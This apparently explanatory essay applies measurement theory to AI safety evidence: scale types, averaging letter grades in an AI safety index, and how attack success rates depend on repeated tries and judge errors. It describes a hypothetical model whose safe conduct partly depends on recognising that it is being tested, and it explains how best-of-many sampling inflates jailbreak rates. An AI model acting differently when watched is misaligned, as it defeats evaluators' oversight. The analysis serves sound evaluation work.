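# Scale types and commensurability when combining governance grades, test error rates and interpretability findings on AI safety

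## What are scale types, and when is arithmetic on them meaningful?

Measurement theory studies how numbers can represent things that are not themselves numbers, and which calculations with those numbers carry information about the things. It developed around physics and psychology, and it matters for AI safety because evidence about an AI system or its developer comes in very different forms. Reviewers read a developer's policies and give a governance grade, usually a letter. Testers try to elicit harmful behaviour from a system and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counted as successful. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained models, write up case findings. For instance, they might describe a pattern of internal activity that represents some concept, and how the model's answers changed when they altered that pattern. People who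 have to choose between two systems would like to combine all this evidence into a single number.

Take two invented systems, X and Y.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Governance grade of the developer | B | C |
| Attack success rate | 8% | 2% |
| Interpretability case finding | A search found no internal representation of being tested | The same search found such a representation; suppressing it raised harmful answers |

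A representation of being tested is a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model processes an input as an evaluation rather than as ordinary use. When researchers suppressed this pattern in Y, harmful answers increased, which suggests that some of Y's good conduct depended on recognising the test.

Adding the three kinds of evidence is not yet a defined operation, because the result depends on choices of notation for which nobody has given a reason. Suppose a B grade scores 3 and a C scores 2, a system gets one point if the search found nothing, and the share of attacks it resisted is added as a fraction. X, which has the better grade, gets 3 + 0.92 + 1 = 4.92, and Y, which has the lower error rate, gets 2 + 0.98 + 0 = 2.98, so X ranks as safer. If the resisted share is written as a percentage instead, X gets 3 + 92 + 1 = 96 and Y gets 2 + 98 + 0 = 100, so Y ranks as safer.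 The ranking can also change when the share stays a fraction, because the one-point steps for the grades and the finding are arbitrary too. With steps of 0.01, Y again scores higher.

### From observations to numbers

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, split the analysis of any measuring procedure into two problems, which they named representation and uniqueness.

The representation problem is to justify assigning numbers at all. A measurer begins with a set of things and some relation that holds among them: minerals and which scratches which, or bodies and which one tips the balance. Suppes and Zinnes call this an empirical relational system. Opposite it stands a set of numbers with a relation of its own, such as "greater than". Solving the problem means showing that some assignment of numbers *f* mirrors the observed relation *R*:

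*a R b* if and only if *f(a) > f(b)*.

The technical name for such an assignment is a homomorphism. Mass has more structure to preserve, because two bodies can be placed on the pan together. Roberts, in *Measurement of Pollution*, writes the additional condition on the numbers for mass as *f(a∘b) = f(a) + f(b)*, where *a∘b* is the two bodies combined. Governance grades have an order, but no obvious equivalent of combining two bodies on a pan.

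Finding numbers that fit a set of things shows little. Suppes and Zinnes point out that for any finite set, one can always construct a numerical system with the same structure by using odd enough relations among the numbers. Writing 3 for a B is therefore no evidence that governance grades measure a quantity.

The uniqueness problem is to determine how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers once one assignment works. "The number of people now in this room is 7" leaves no freedom. "Stendhal weighed 150" has no clear meaning until someone names the unit, but the claim that he weighed 1.42 times as much as Jane Austen means the same in pounds and kilograms. For ordinary temperature, we can choose both the unit and the zero point. An admissible transformation recodes the numbers into another, equally good set, and the class of all admissible transformations determines the scale type.

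To identify that class, one has to know the observed structure and the numerical relations that are supposed to match it, as well as the numbers themselves. Marchant gives the example of saying that one can of corn weighs twice as much as another. This is meaningful if the weights come from a balance, but not if people rated the cans from 1 (light) to 5 (heavy), even though both procedures measure weight. Scale type depends on the measuring procedure, so one can't determine what kind of scale "safety" has without specifying how it is measured.

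### Five scale types

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether it was possible to measure human sensation, and after seven years its 19 members still disagreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that measurement comes in several forms. He classified scales as nominal, ordinal, interval or ratio, according to which transformations of their values leave them still serving their purpose. Suppes and Zinnes also list the absolute scale, which permits no change to its values. The AI examples in the first four rows below come from Perrier (2025), *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*.

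| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one recoding | numbers on football shirts | type of model architecture |
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing *f*: if *x < y*, then *f(x) < f(y)* | hardness of minerals | position on a leaderboard |
| Interval | *f(x) = ax + b*, with *a > 0* | temperature in Celsius | capability score from an item response model |
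| Ratio | *f(x) = ax*, with *a > 0* | mass | energy used in training |
| Absolute | *f(x) = x* | number of people in a room | number of successful attempts in one test run |

An item response model is a statistical model that infers a subject's underlying ability from which test items it gets right. The zero point of the ability score is a convention, so the score belongs in the interval row.

Each class of transformations in the table contains the one below it. Multiplying by a positive constant is a special case of *ax + b*, which is a special case of a strictly increasing function, and so on up the table. Numbers on a scale that allows fewer recodings carry more information, because more statements about them stay true under every allowed recoding.

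Perrier classifies a model's parameter count as a ratio scale, and Stevens likewise treated counting as the foremost ratio scale. On Suppes and Zinnes's account, a count is absolute, since the number of members in a collection leaves no unit to choose. The difference matters little in practice, because any statement that stays true under every change of unit is also meaningful on an absolute scale, where no change is allowed. There are also more than five types of scale. Suppes and Zinnes describe a "hyperordinal" scale, which preserves the order of differences but not their sizes, so 1, 2, 4, 8 may be recoded as 1, 2, 5, 15. Reviewers who could say that the step from D to C is bigger than the step from B to A, but not how much bigger, would have something like a hyperordinal scale.

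Stevens also suggested testing a scale of doubtful type by checking which changes to the numbers leave them fit for their purpose. If you can add a constant, the scale is not a ratio scale. If you can square the values, it is not an interval scale either. If you can swap any two values, it is only nominal. Letter grades coded 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 rank developers exactly as well as 16, 9, 4, 1, 0 do, so by this test they are at most ordinal, unless the reviewers intended the gaps between grades to be meaningful.

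### Which statements survive recoding

*Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) defines a meaningful statement in the form that matters for mixed evidence: its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation, applied independently to each scale in the statement. The idea goes back to Suppes and Zinnes.

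It is not meaningful to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C, because the ratio depends on the scale. The same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F, and 68 is not twice 50. Ratios of temperature differences, however, are meaningful. In an example from Suppes and Zinnes, the maximum temperature goes from 60°F to 79°F to 99°F over three days, so the first rise is 0.95 times the second. Converting to Celsius changes all three readings but not the 0.95, because subtraction cancels the arbitrary zero and division cancels the arbitrary unit.

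"This developer has the higher median grade" passes. Suppose reviewers grade two developers in three areas each, and the first gets A, C and F while the second gets B, B and D. The median grades are C and B. Any coding that keeps the letters in order puts the second developer's median above the first's. (With an even number of grades the median can fall between two letters, and the usual midpoint brings spacing back in. Stevens rules out interpolation of this sort on an ordinal scale.)

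If letter grades are only ordinal, it is not meaningful to say that one developer has a higher mean grade than another, because the result can depend on how the letters are coded. Suppose the letters from A to F are coded as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and the first developer averages 3 and the second 3.33. If the codes are changed to 100, 75, 65, 40, 30, which keeps the order of the grades, the first developer averages 65 and the second 63.33. The numbers come from Roberts, who used them for ratings of how loud machines are. He adds that someone could insist that equal spacing was part of the rating scale from the start, in which case the scale is not ordinal and the example does not apply. It is still disputed whether ordinal data rule out averaging altogether or only certain conclusions from averages. *Measured Inference* describes an intermediate position that any statistic may be calculated, but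 only meaningful hypotheses are of scientific interest.

The test applies to whole statements, so these results are not a list of permitted operations. On an interval scale, "the mean temperature in January was higher than in February" is meaningful although it involves addition, but "Monday's and Tuesday's temperatures add up to more than Wednesday's" is not. Suppes and Zinnes show this with readings of 1, 2 and 2. The sum 1 + 2 exceeds 2, but moving the zero by one degree changes the claim to 0 + 1 > 1, which is false.

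The word "independently" in the definition matters most when a statement mixes scales. Suppose someone claims that weight plus height comes to the same total for every person in a group. Both are ratio scales, the strongest type apart from counting. But we can change pounds to kilograms without changing inches, so *x + y* becomes *kx + my* with *k* and *m* unrelated, and in general the totals are no longer equal. Suppes and Zinnes conclude that the claim is meaningless, but they deny that this is because weight and height are physically different. The reason is how much each scale is allowed to change. If the only permitted change were adding a constant to each scale, the claim would be meaningful, because every person's total would shift by the same amount. The sum for X and Y failed for the same reason as this one. Some other merging functions, which are rules that turn several scores into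 one, are less affected by independent recoding than a sum is.

### Meaningful, true and valid

A meaningful statement can be false. Roberts gives the example "I weigh 1000 times what the Statue of Liberty weighs", which is meaningful because it is false in every unit of weight.

A meaningful statement can also be true and still mislead. In the early 1970s, analysts added up the mass of all pollutants in the air and concluded that carbon monoxide made up over half of air pollution. The conclusion is technically meaningful because every pollutant was measured in the same unit of mass. But a gram of carbon monoxide does far less harm than a gram of nitrogen oxides. US standards based on health effects over 24 hours allowed 7,800 units of carbon monoxide but only 330 of nitrogen oxides. Roberts reports that when analysts weighted each pollutant by severity, carbon monoxide fell to just over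 2% of the total. Adding up the masses did not measure harm, and neither does a tally of successful attacks that counts a rude answer and a working weapon design as one each.

Invariance under recoding does not show that a number is valid, meaning that it measures what its users take it to measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) applies this idea to safety tests as construct validity, the relation between a benchmark's tasks and the real harms they stand in for. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives contamination as a clear case of a benchmark losing its validity. If test items have leaked into the training data of a system's newer version, comparing its scores with the older version's no longer measures the ability the benchmark was built for, even though the scale type of the scores has not changed.

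"X's attack success rate is four times Y's" is a meaningful and true statement about one test, but it is doubtful that the ratio reflects conduct outside the test, especially for Y. Y gave more harmful answers when researchers suppressed its representation of being tested. One piece of evidence in the table may therefore affect how another should be read, and adding up separate points cannot account for this.

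### Ranking without a common unit

Two scales are commensurable when there is a justified rate at which a difference on one offsets a difference on the other. For example, there would have to be a reason for saying that a given number of percentage points of attack success rate offsets the step from C to B. The points scheme for X and Y included such a rate, but nobody had justified it, and better notation would not supply the justification. The rate also changed by a factor of 100 when fractions became percentages.

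Two items can be comparable without sharing a unit of value. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang calls items incommensurable when no cardinal unit can represent the value of both, and incomparable when no relation such as better, worse or equally good holds between them. Justice and mercy are plausibly incommensurable, but a state policy of proportionate punishment still does more for the state's political legitimacy than a traffic warden's mercy over one parking ticket. Incomparable items, however, are always incommensurable, because a shared unit would provide a comparison.

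The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" for pairs where neither item is better and the two are not equally good. It notes that other philosophers use the word where items can be ranked but not measured on a cardinal scale, as when oatmeal is clearly a better breakfast than cereal but nobody can say by how much. This second sense matters for adding scores, because a sum requires an exchange rate between the scales even when a ranking does not. If X's attack success rate had also been 2%, anyone judging by grade and attack success rate alone could have ranked X first without an exchange rate. But X has the better grade and Y has the lower attack success rate, so ranking them requires something beyond those two figures.

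Comparing the safety of two systems requires first saying what "safer" means. Chang argues that every comparison is made with respect to a "covering consideration". A stick is not simply greater than a billiard ball, but it can be longer or lighter. Y is better at resisting the attacks in this test, while X has the better developer by the reviewers' criteria. If the consideration is how each model behaves when nothing signals a test, the governance grade and the test error rate give little direct guidance, and the interpretability finding counts against Y, at least on its most natural reading.

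### A measurement theory for AI

Perrier complains that evaluation research currently resembles "a sort of wild-west of largely incommensurable practices", and proposes to apply the representational theory described above to AI as a whole. The proposal would combine that theory with measure theory (the mathematics underlying probability) and with methods from metrology and psychometrics, which deal with physical standards and with hidden traits such as intelligence. Perrier's most concrete suggestion is that anyone who claims to have measured something should declare the empirical system, the numerical system, the mapping between them, and the transformations that leave the information unchanged.

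Perrier sketches this programme in an extended abstract and leaves the full treatment to later work. The abstract also lists several obstacles. A system may excel at some tasks and lag at others, in which case no single ordering by capability exists. Further training can change the property during measurement, and many developers keep their systems closed to inspection.

The disclosure rule is still useful as it stands, if only because it shows which measures are hard to declare a scale for. For governance grades, one can fill in all four entries: developers in the order reviewers place them, numbers under "greater than", any coding that respects the order, and all strictly increasing recodings. For an attack success rate, one can at least begin with the attempts and a judge's verdicts on them. For the interpretability findings on X and Y, even the first entry is hard to fill in, because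 it is hard to name the relation among findings that the numbers should preserve.

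## Can governance grades be averaged?

If letter grades are only ordinal, changing the numbers assigned to the letters can change which developer has the higher mean. Organisations that grade AI developers average the letters anyway. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) publishes letters for each area of safety practice alongside overall scores to two decimal places. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and the index's July 2026 edition grades nine AI companies.

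### From evidence to a score

The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, from whistleblowing policies to benchmark results, and sorted them into six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each domain they were assigned. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the scale American universities use for grade averages: A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33, an F.

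Coding the letters this way puts whole letters one point apart, which assumes that moving from F to D counts as much as moving from C to B. The reviewers worked from a short description of each letter. In the Risk Assessment domain, a B meant robust assessments with limited external review, a C meant partial assessments with little external input, a D meant fragmented assessments with no external review, and an F meant no credible assessment. These descriptions put the grades in order but don't establish that the steps between them are equal. Someone who thinks that having any credible assessment matters most could reasonably put a much wider gap between F and D.

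Averaging across reviewers assumes that they all share this spacing. Suppose one reviewer gives two companies a B and a D, while another, who rarely strays far from C, gives them a C- and a C+. The reviewers disagree about which company is better, but the first company has the higher average, 2.35 to 1.65, because the reviewer who prefers it uses more of the scale. A reviewer who marks every company down by the same amount does less harm, since the order within the domain stays the same. Such differences in strictness matter more when comparing editions, because the panel changes. Two of the eight reviewers from the December 2025 edition had left by July, and one new reviewer had joined. Over the same period, OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which lowered its letter grade from C+ to C. The change in the panel could easily account for a drop that small. Statistical models can correct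 for reviewers' different standards, but they need the individual grades, which the institute keeps confidential.

Averaging the domains with equal weights assumes by default that a point is worth the same in each. Existential Safety covers a company's plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Information Sharing covers practices such as publishing the instructions given to a model and signing voluntary codes. A company that drops from D to F in Existential Safety can make up for it by rising from C to B in Information Sharing.

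The letters also already reflect test results. For the Current Harms domain, reviewers saw the companies' results on four sets of safety benchmarks, along with their records on matters such as privacy, serious incidents and military work. One benchmark, Stanford's AIR-Bench, measures the share of requests a model appropriately refused. Z.ai's model scored 0.94, Alibaba Cloud's 0.86 and Mistral's 0.40. Reviewers had to convert figures like these into a letter using descriptions such as "rare moderate failures" for a B and "occasional moderate failures" for a C. Z.ai and Alibaba both received a C-. Meta received a D-, although none of the four benchmark sets had results for its model.

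So adding an attack success rate to a grade of this kind may count test results twice. If the B for system X's developer and the C for system Y's developer came from such an index, the C might already include some credit for Y's low attack success rate.

### xAI and Meta in December 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) ranked xAI fourth with 1.17 and Meta sixth with 1.10. They received the same letters in four domains. In Current Harms, xAI got an F and Meta a D+, while in Information Sharing, xAI got a C and Meta a D-. Under the official coding, each company's two letters add up to 2.0 (0 + 2.0 for xAI and 1.3 + 0.7 for Meta), so the companies tie on letter grades.

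Codings that keep the letters in order can put either company ahead:

| Coding of the letters | xAI, mean of six letters | Meta, mean of six letters |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| C and every higher grade worth 0.5 more | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Every grade except F worth 0.5 more | 1.22 | 1.30 |

Both alternatives are plausible. The one that favours xAI would suit a reader who thinks practices become adequate at a C, and the one that favours Meta would suit a reader who cares most about avoiding outright failure.

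The published scores are higher than 0.88 because each letter covers a band of averages and appears to mark its bottom. Alibaba's overall score of 0.98 in December earned a D-, although 0.98 is much closer to the 1.0 of a D. If so, a D+ covers averages from 1.3 up to 1.7, and an F covers those below 0.7. (The July report is inconsistent about one score, listing OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in the results table and as a C+ in the text.) xAI's lead over Meta therefore came from decimals that the published letters don't show. These decimals also depend on the official spacing because they are averages of coded grades, and outsiders can't recompute them under another coding.

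This matters when reading news about the index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had climbed from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. In July, Meta's letter was at least as good as xAI's in every domain and better in five, so no recoding of the letters can put xAI ahead. But the letters don't support the December order in the same way, and both moves were counted from that order.

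### Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai in July 2026

In the July edition, the Future of Life Institute gives Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai the same letter grades in five domains. Alibaba gets a D- in Governance and Accountability and Z.ai gets an F, yet Z.ai has the higher overall score, 0.88 to Alibaba's 0.87.

Coding the letters officially gives Z.ai a mean of 0.57 and Alibaba 0.68. This looks like an error, but the bands can account for it. If each letter marks the bottom of its band, Z.ai's letters are compatible with any overall score from 0.57 up to about 1.07, and Alibaba's with any score from 0.68 up to about 1.12. Both published scores fall inside these ranges. Z.ai only needs to have sat slightly higher within some of the letters that the two companies share. (Rounding to the nearest letter would not work, because Z.ai's score could then be no higher than about 0.82.)

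A difference of 0.01 is also small for a panel of this size. If all seven reviewers grade a domain and one raises a company from a C- to a C, the company's overall score rises by 0.3/7/6, or about 0.007. With four reviewers, it rises by 0.0125. The order of Z.ai and Alibaba could therefore depend on one reviewer changing one grade by one notch.

### Rankings that no recoding can change

Sorting each company's six letters from best to worst and comparing companies position by position shows which rankings don't depend on the numbers assigned to the letters. If one company's letter is at least as good as another's in every position, its mean is at least as high under every coding that keeps the letters in order, as long as the same coding applies to all domains and the domains have equal weight.

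The converse also holds. Suppose the company that is ahead overall has a worse letter in, say, fifth position. Then the other company gets some letter or better at least five times, while the leader does so at most four times. A coding with a large gap just below that letter and tiny gaps everywhere else reverses the ranking.

These are the July letters in sorted form:

| Company | Published score | Domain letters, best to worst |
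|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B+, B, B-, B-, C+, D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | B-, C+, C+, C, C, D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | B-, C+, C, C, C-, D |
| Meta | 1.32 | C-, D+, D+, D+, D-, F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C-, D, D-, F, F, F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C-, D, D-, D-, F, F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D, D, D-, F, F, F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D-, D-, F, F, F, F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | D-, F, F, F, F, F |

Every neighbouring pair except Z.ai and Alibaba passes. For example, when Anthropic's and OpenAI's letters are each sorted from best to worst, Anthropic's is higher at every position except the last, where they are equal. The fifth-best letters are a C+ for Anthropic and a C for OpenAI. So the July ranking depends little on the choice of 4.3, 4.0, 3.7 and so on as values for the letters, at least at this last step.

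The December edition looks worse because three of its seven neighbouring pairs fail: xAI and Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek, and DeepSeek and Alibaba. The top three companies keep their order in both editions, but the order of the other five in December depends heavily on the spacing between grades.

Equal weights do more of the work for some pairs than for others. Alibaba's letters sort above xAI's, but xAI has the better letter in Risk Assessment and in Safety Frameworks. Under the official coding, tripling the weight of these two domains would put xAI's letters ahead. Anthropic's letters equal or beat OpenAI's in each domain separately, so their order survives any choice of domain weights as well. (Comparisons of this kind don't even need the measures to share a scale, which makes them useful for more mixed evidence.)

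The test doesn't show how recoding would affect the averaging of reviewers' grades, because it starts from domain letters that are already averages. An A and an F from two reviewers average to a C, as do two Cs, but recoding the grades would usually give the two pairs different averages. Applying the test to the reviewers' own grades would require the institute to publish them, which it could do without names.

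*Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* treats the same problem statistically. It examines when researchers may compare two sets of ordinal ratings by comparing a single summary number for each. One of its four models is stochastic dominance, in which one group is at least as likely as the other to reach each level of the scale. Sorting the letters checks six grades for this pattern.

### The dispute over means of ordinal data

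Stevens held that means and standard deviations should not be used with ordinal scales, but he conceded that researchers who computed them anyway often got useful results. Statisticians and psychologists have argued about the restriction ever since.

Frederic Lord replied with a story in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). A professor sells shirt numbers to college football players from a vending machine, and the first-year players complain that theirs are too low. A statistician compares the mean of their numbers with the mean of the machine's whole stock and finds that a random draw would almost never give a mean that low. The professor protests that the numbers are only labels, but the calculation is sound regardless of what they stand for.

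Lord was right about the question in his story, whether someone had tampered with the machine. We can similarly use a mean to test whether the index's panel, under the official coding, gave Anthropic higher marks than Mistral by more than chance would explain. But the players were complaining about the numbers on their shirts, not how well they played, whereas people who consult a governance grade usually want to know about the developer's practices.

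In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), Paul Velleman and Leland Wilkinson argued that scale type depends on the question as well as the data. They describe a reception where guests received consecutively numbered raffle tickets at the door. When the organisers announced 126 as the winning number, one guest compared it with her own ticket, using it as a label. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, using it as a count. Both uses were correct. Similarly, governance grades are not necessarily ordinal just because they are letters. Averaging them would be defensible if reviewers agreed in advance that each notch stood for an equal improvement, and graded accordingly. The descriptions that the institute gave its reviewers don't include this requirement.

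David Hand's *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* (1996) traces much of the dispute to different ideas of what measurement is. One is the representational view of Suppes and Zinnes. Another is the operational view, which defines a measurement as whatever a specified procedure yields. On this view, Anthropic's score of 2.66 needs no defence, because it is by definition the output of the institute's procedure, but it also supports very few conclusions. Anyone who reads 2.66 as an amount of good practice, or trades it off against an attack success rate, has to return to the representational question of whether the score corresponds to such an amount.

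*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) examines what goes wrong in practice when researchers treat ratings as evenly spaced measurements. Liddell and Kruschke surveyed articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, which run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". According to *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching slides, all 68 of the surveyed articles that analysed ordinal data treated the ratings this way. Liddell and Kruschke then simulated ratings from a model in which thresholds divide each person's judgement on a continuous scale into the available answers. Standard tests on the ratings found differences where the underlying means were equal, missed differences that existed, and sometimes put the groups in the wrong order. Averaging several ratings did not fix these errors, so an index that averages six domains could have them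 too.

An invented example shows how averaging grades can reverse the order of two developers. Suppose the thresholds between F, D, C, B and A lie at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 on the underlying scale, so coding the letters as 0 to 4 seems harmless. Reviewers' judgements are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for developer P, and a mean of -0.5 and a standard deviation of 2 for developer Q. P is better on average on the underlying scale, but reviewers disagree much more about Q.

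| | F | D | C | B | A | Mean of coded grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer P | 84% | 16% | under 1% | 0% | 0% | 0.16 |
| Developer Q | 69% | 15% | 9% | 4% | 2% | 0.56 |

Q gets the higher mean grade because reviewers who think it is far below failing can't give it less than an F, while those who like it can give it a higher grade. This limit matters for the real index too, since 18 of the 54 domain grades in July were Fs.

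Geoffrey Norman defended the ordinary methods in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics* (2010). He pointed to decades of studies in which common tests kept their error rates despite skewed data, small samples and few answer levels. When he reanalysed real ratings, correlations computed from the scores barely differed from those computed from ranks. Jones (2021) also cites older work that found little loss from ordinary regression on scales with five or more levels, then turns to the later demonstrations of serious errors.

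Norman largely answers a different question from Liddell and Kruschke. Norman shows that a test of whether two mean ratings differ is reliable for that purpose, while Liddell and Kruschke show that the mean can misrepresent the underlying judgements. The index has thirteen possible grades, from A+ to F, which addresses the worry about coarse scales. But the extra grades don't help with P and Q, because F is still the lowest grade. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) agree with Liddell and Kruschke and provide a tutorial on regression models designed for ordinal data.

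### Reversing the happiness rankings

The P and Q example also shows the limits of the sorted-grade test. Q's letters have a higher average than P's under every recoding because, for each grade above F, Q is more likely to reach it. P has the higher average only if we assume that the underlying judgements are normally distributed. The ordered-probit model recommended by Liddell and Kruschke relies on the same assumption, which Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang criticised in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019).

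Surveys often ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Economists fit a model with an underlying normal distribution for each group and compare the means. Bond and Lang pointed out that the underlying scale has no natural spacing either, so one can stretch it just as one can recode the letters. If a judgement *h* has mean μ and standard deviation σ, stretching it exponentially gives

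mean of exp(*ch*) = exp(*c*μ + *c*²σ²/2).

The spread now contributes to the mean, and its contribution grows faster with *c* than μ's does. So if two groups have different spreads, some stretch of this kind will reverse their ranking. The *c* required may be negative, in which case a minus sign in front of the stretch keeps the order of the scale. For P and Q, the ranking reverses once *c* exceeds about 0.27, where each step up the scale is about 31% larger than the step below it. Bond and Lang applied stretches like this to nine prominent areas of happiness research and reversed the standard results in each.

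Critics replied that one must also ask how strange a scale the reversal would require. In *How threatening are transformations of reported happiness to subjective wellbeing research?* (2020), Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik found that for many standard results a reversal was either impossible or required people to use the answer scale in a strongly uneven way. In *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2022), Le-Yu Chen and colleagues proposed comparing medians instead, and P's underlying median stays above Q's however the scale is stretched. But estimating these medians from the letters still requires a model, because the median letter is an F for both.

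Bond and Lang show that switching to an ordinal model does not reveal the true ranking without further assumptions. Their critics supply a sensible standard for published grades, which is to state how uneven the spacing must be before a ranking changes. This is sometimes easy to work out. After removing the letters that Meta and DeepSeek had in common in December 2025, Meta has a D+ and a D- left and DeepSeek has a C- and an F. Meta ranks higher if the step from F to D- is worth more than the step from D+ to C-. In the official coding, these steps are 0.7 and 0.4. If all thirteen grades were evenly spaced, the two companies would tie, so a modest change in spacing could reverse their order. No spacing of the letters would reverse the order of Anthropic and Mistral.

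### A scale with one gap to choose

The spacing is easier to inspect in the AI Pluralism Index because it uses so few levels. Mushkani (2025) designed the index in *Measuring What Matters* to measure how much people affected by AI systems can influence those systems. Many of its indicators have three levels: no evidence, partial evidence and verified strong practice. Mushkani codes these as 0, 1 and 2 and rescales them to 0, 0.5 and 1. He then averages the indicators within each of four equally weighted pillars, and averages the pillars.

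The levels have a clear order, but giving partial evidence half a point is a choice. It makes two partially documented practices equal to one verified practice and one missing one. For example, a company's own accessibility claim with no stated scope earns half a point, while independent verification earns a full point. If partial evidence earned 0.3 points, a developer with one verified practice and one missing one would rank above a developer with two partially documented ones, and at 0.7 it would rank below. The sensitivity checks that Mushkani describes vary the indicators, the pillars and the weights, but not this value. Recomputing the ranking with several values between 0 and 1 for partial credit would be an easy addition. Yes-or-no indicators don't have this problem, because they have only one gap between levels and its size is the indicator's weight.

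Missing evidence probably matters more in this index than the half point does. Mushkani proposes reporting a lower score that counts unknown indicators as 0, an upper score that counts them as 1, and a score based on the known indicators alone. In the pilot, OpenAI scored 0.32 on known indicators, with evidence for about 40% of them, and Anthropic scored 0.20, with evidence for about 28%. If the evidence were spread evenly across the pillars, OpenAI's range would be roughly 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's roughly 0.06 to 0.78, so we can't tell from the pilot scores which company has the better practices.

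## Is a test error rate a ratio-scale measure of safety?

Letter grades need a coding before anyone can average them, but an attack success rate is a number from the start, so it looks like firmer ground. The ratio between system X's 8% and system Y's 2% is meaningful as a statement about the test, since a count of successes has a true zero. (Sample size still matters. With 100 attempts each, 8 successes against 2 would fit a true ratio anywhere from just under 1 to about 18.)

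The claim that Y is four times as safe as X requires a link between how often a system fails the test and how safe it is. Often the strongest defensible link is that a safer system fails less often. In that case, any recoding that keeps the rates in the same order represents safety equally well. One such recoding is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of failures to successes. In percentage points, a rise from 2% to 8% is as large as a rise from 50% to 56%, but in log-odds it is six times as large. Latent-trait models of benchmarks choose a scale of this sort, based on their own assumptions. The same figure can therefore be a ratio-scale measure of frequency and only an ordinal measure of safety. It may not even be ordinal, since two rates can differ because of how the testers counted attempts or judged responses.

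### What the rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. Testers run a particular set of attacks to draw conclusions about attacks they did not run, much as researchers run a drug trial to inform the treatment of future patients. The probability depends on which harmful goals attackers pursue and how often, on what counts as success, and on conditions such as the attackers' resources and access to the system.

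Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough for a comparison of rates to support a conclusion about safety. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A trial that compared three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. Measurement validity requires that the observed rates measure those probabilities.

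Their main example of incoherence comes from a paper by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack on the model Llama 2 13B Chat and 0.31 for an established rival. Huang's team generated one response to each harmful request for the rival, but 392 for their own method. They then had a scoring model pick the most promising of the 392 and counted a success if the judge agreed. Even if each response has only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%.

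To see how much the counting method mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of the same 100 harmful requests under each of 49 sampling settings. On the 13B chat model, the single-response success rate stayed around 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the responses are), but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. Raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed on a given try, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost none, and a small chance on each try can make at least one success likely over many tries. In another run, on 160 requests and the smaller 7B chat model, repeating each unmodified request 50 times gave a rate of 0.83. An earlier study had reported 0.31 for a single try at those requests and 0.88 for the best of 17 jailbreaks (techniques for getting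 round a model's refusals). The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough.

The number of tries can change the order of two systems as well as the ratio. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Suppose the 8% and 2% for X and Y are single-try rates:

| How the failures are distributed | One try per request | At least one success in 50 tries |
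|---|---|---|
| X: 8 requests in 100 always succeed, the rest never | 8% | 8% |
| X: every request succeeds 8% of the time | 8% | 98% |
| Y: 2 requests in 100 always succeed, the rest never | 2% | 2% |
| Y: every request succeeds 2% of the time | 2% | 64% |

If X's failures are concentrated in a few requests and Y's are spread thinly, Y looks safer against someone who tries once, but X looks much safer against someone who keeps trying. The single-attempt and repeated-attempt failure rates are both sound frequencies, so choosing between them requires a view about who the attackers are.

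### Errors by the judge

Testers rarely check every response by hand, so a judge, often another model, decides which attacks succeeded. Suppose the judge catches a share *t* of the truly harmful responses and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

*t*α + *f*(1 − α) = *f* + (*t* − *f*)α.

This has the form *ax* + *b*, the admissible transformation of an interval scale. If the judge makes errors at the same rates on every system, but nobody knows those rates, the measured rate is only an interval-scale measure of the true one, provided the judge flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones. Ratios of measured rates are therefore not meaningful. If the judge wrongly flags just 1% of harmless responses, X's true rate is seven times Y's rather than four times, and if it wrongly flags 2%, Y may never have failed.

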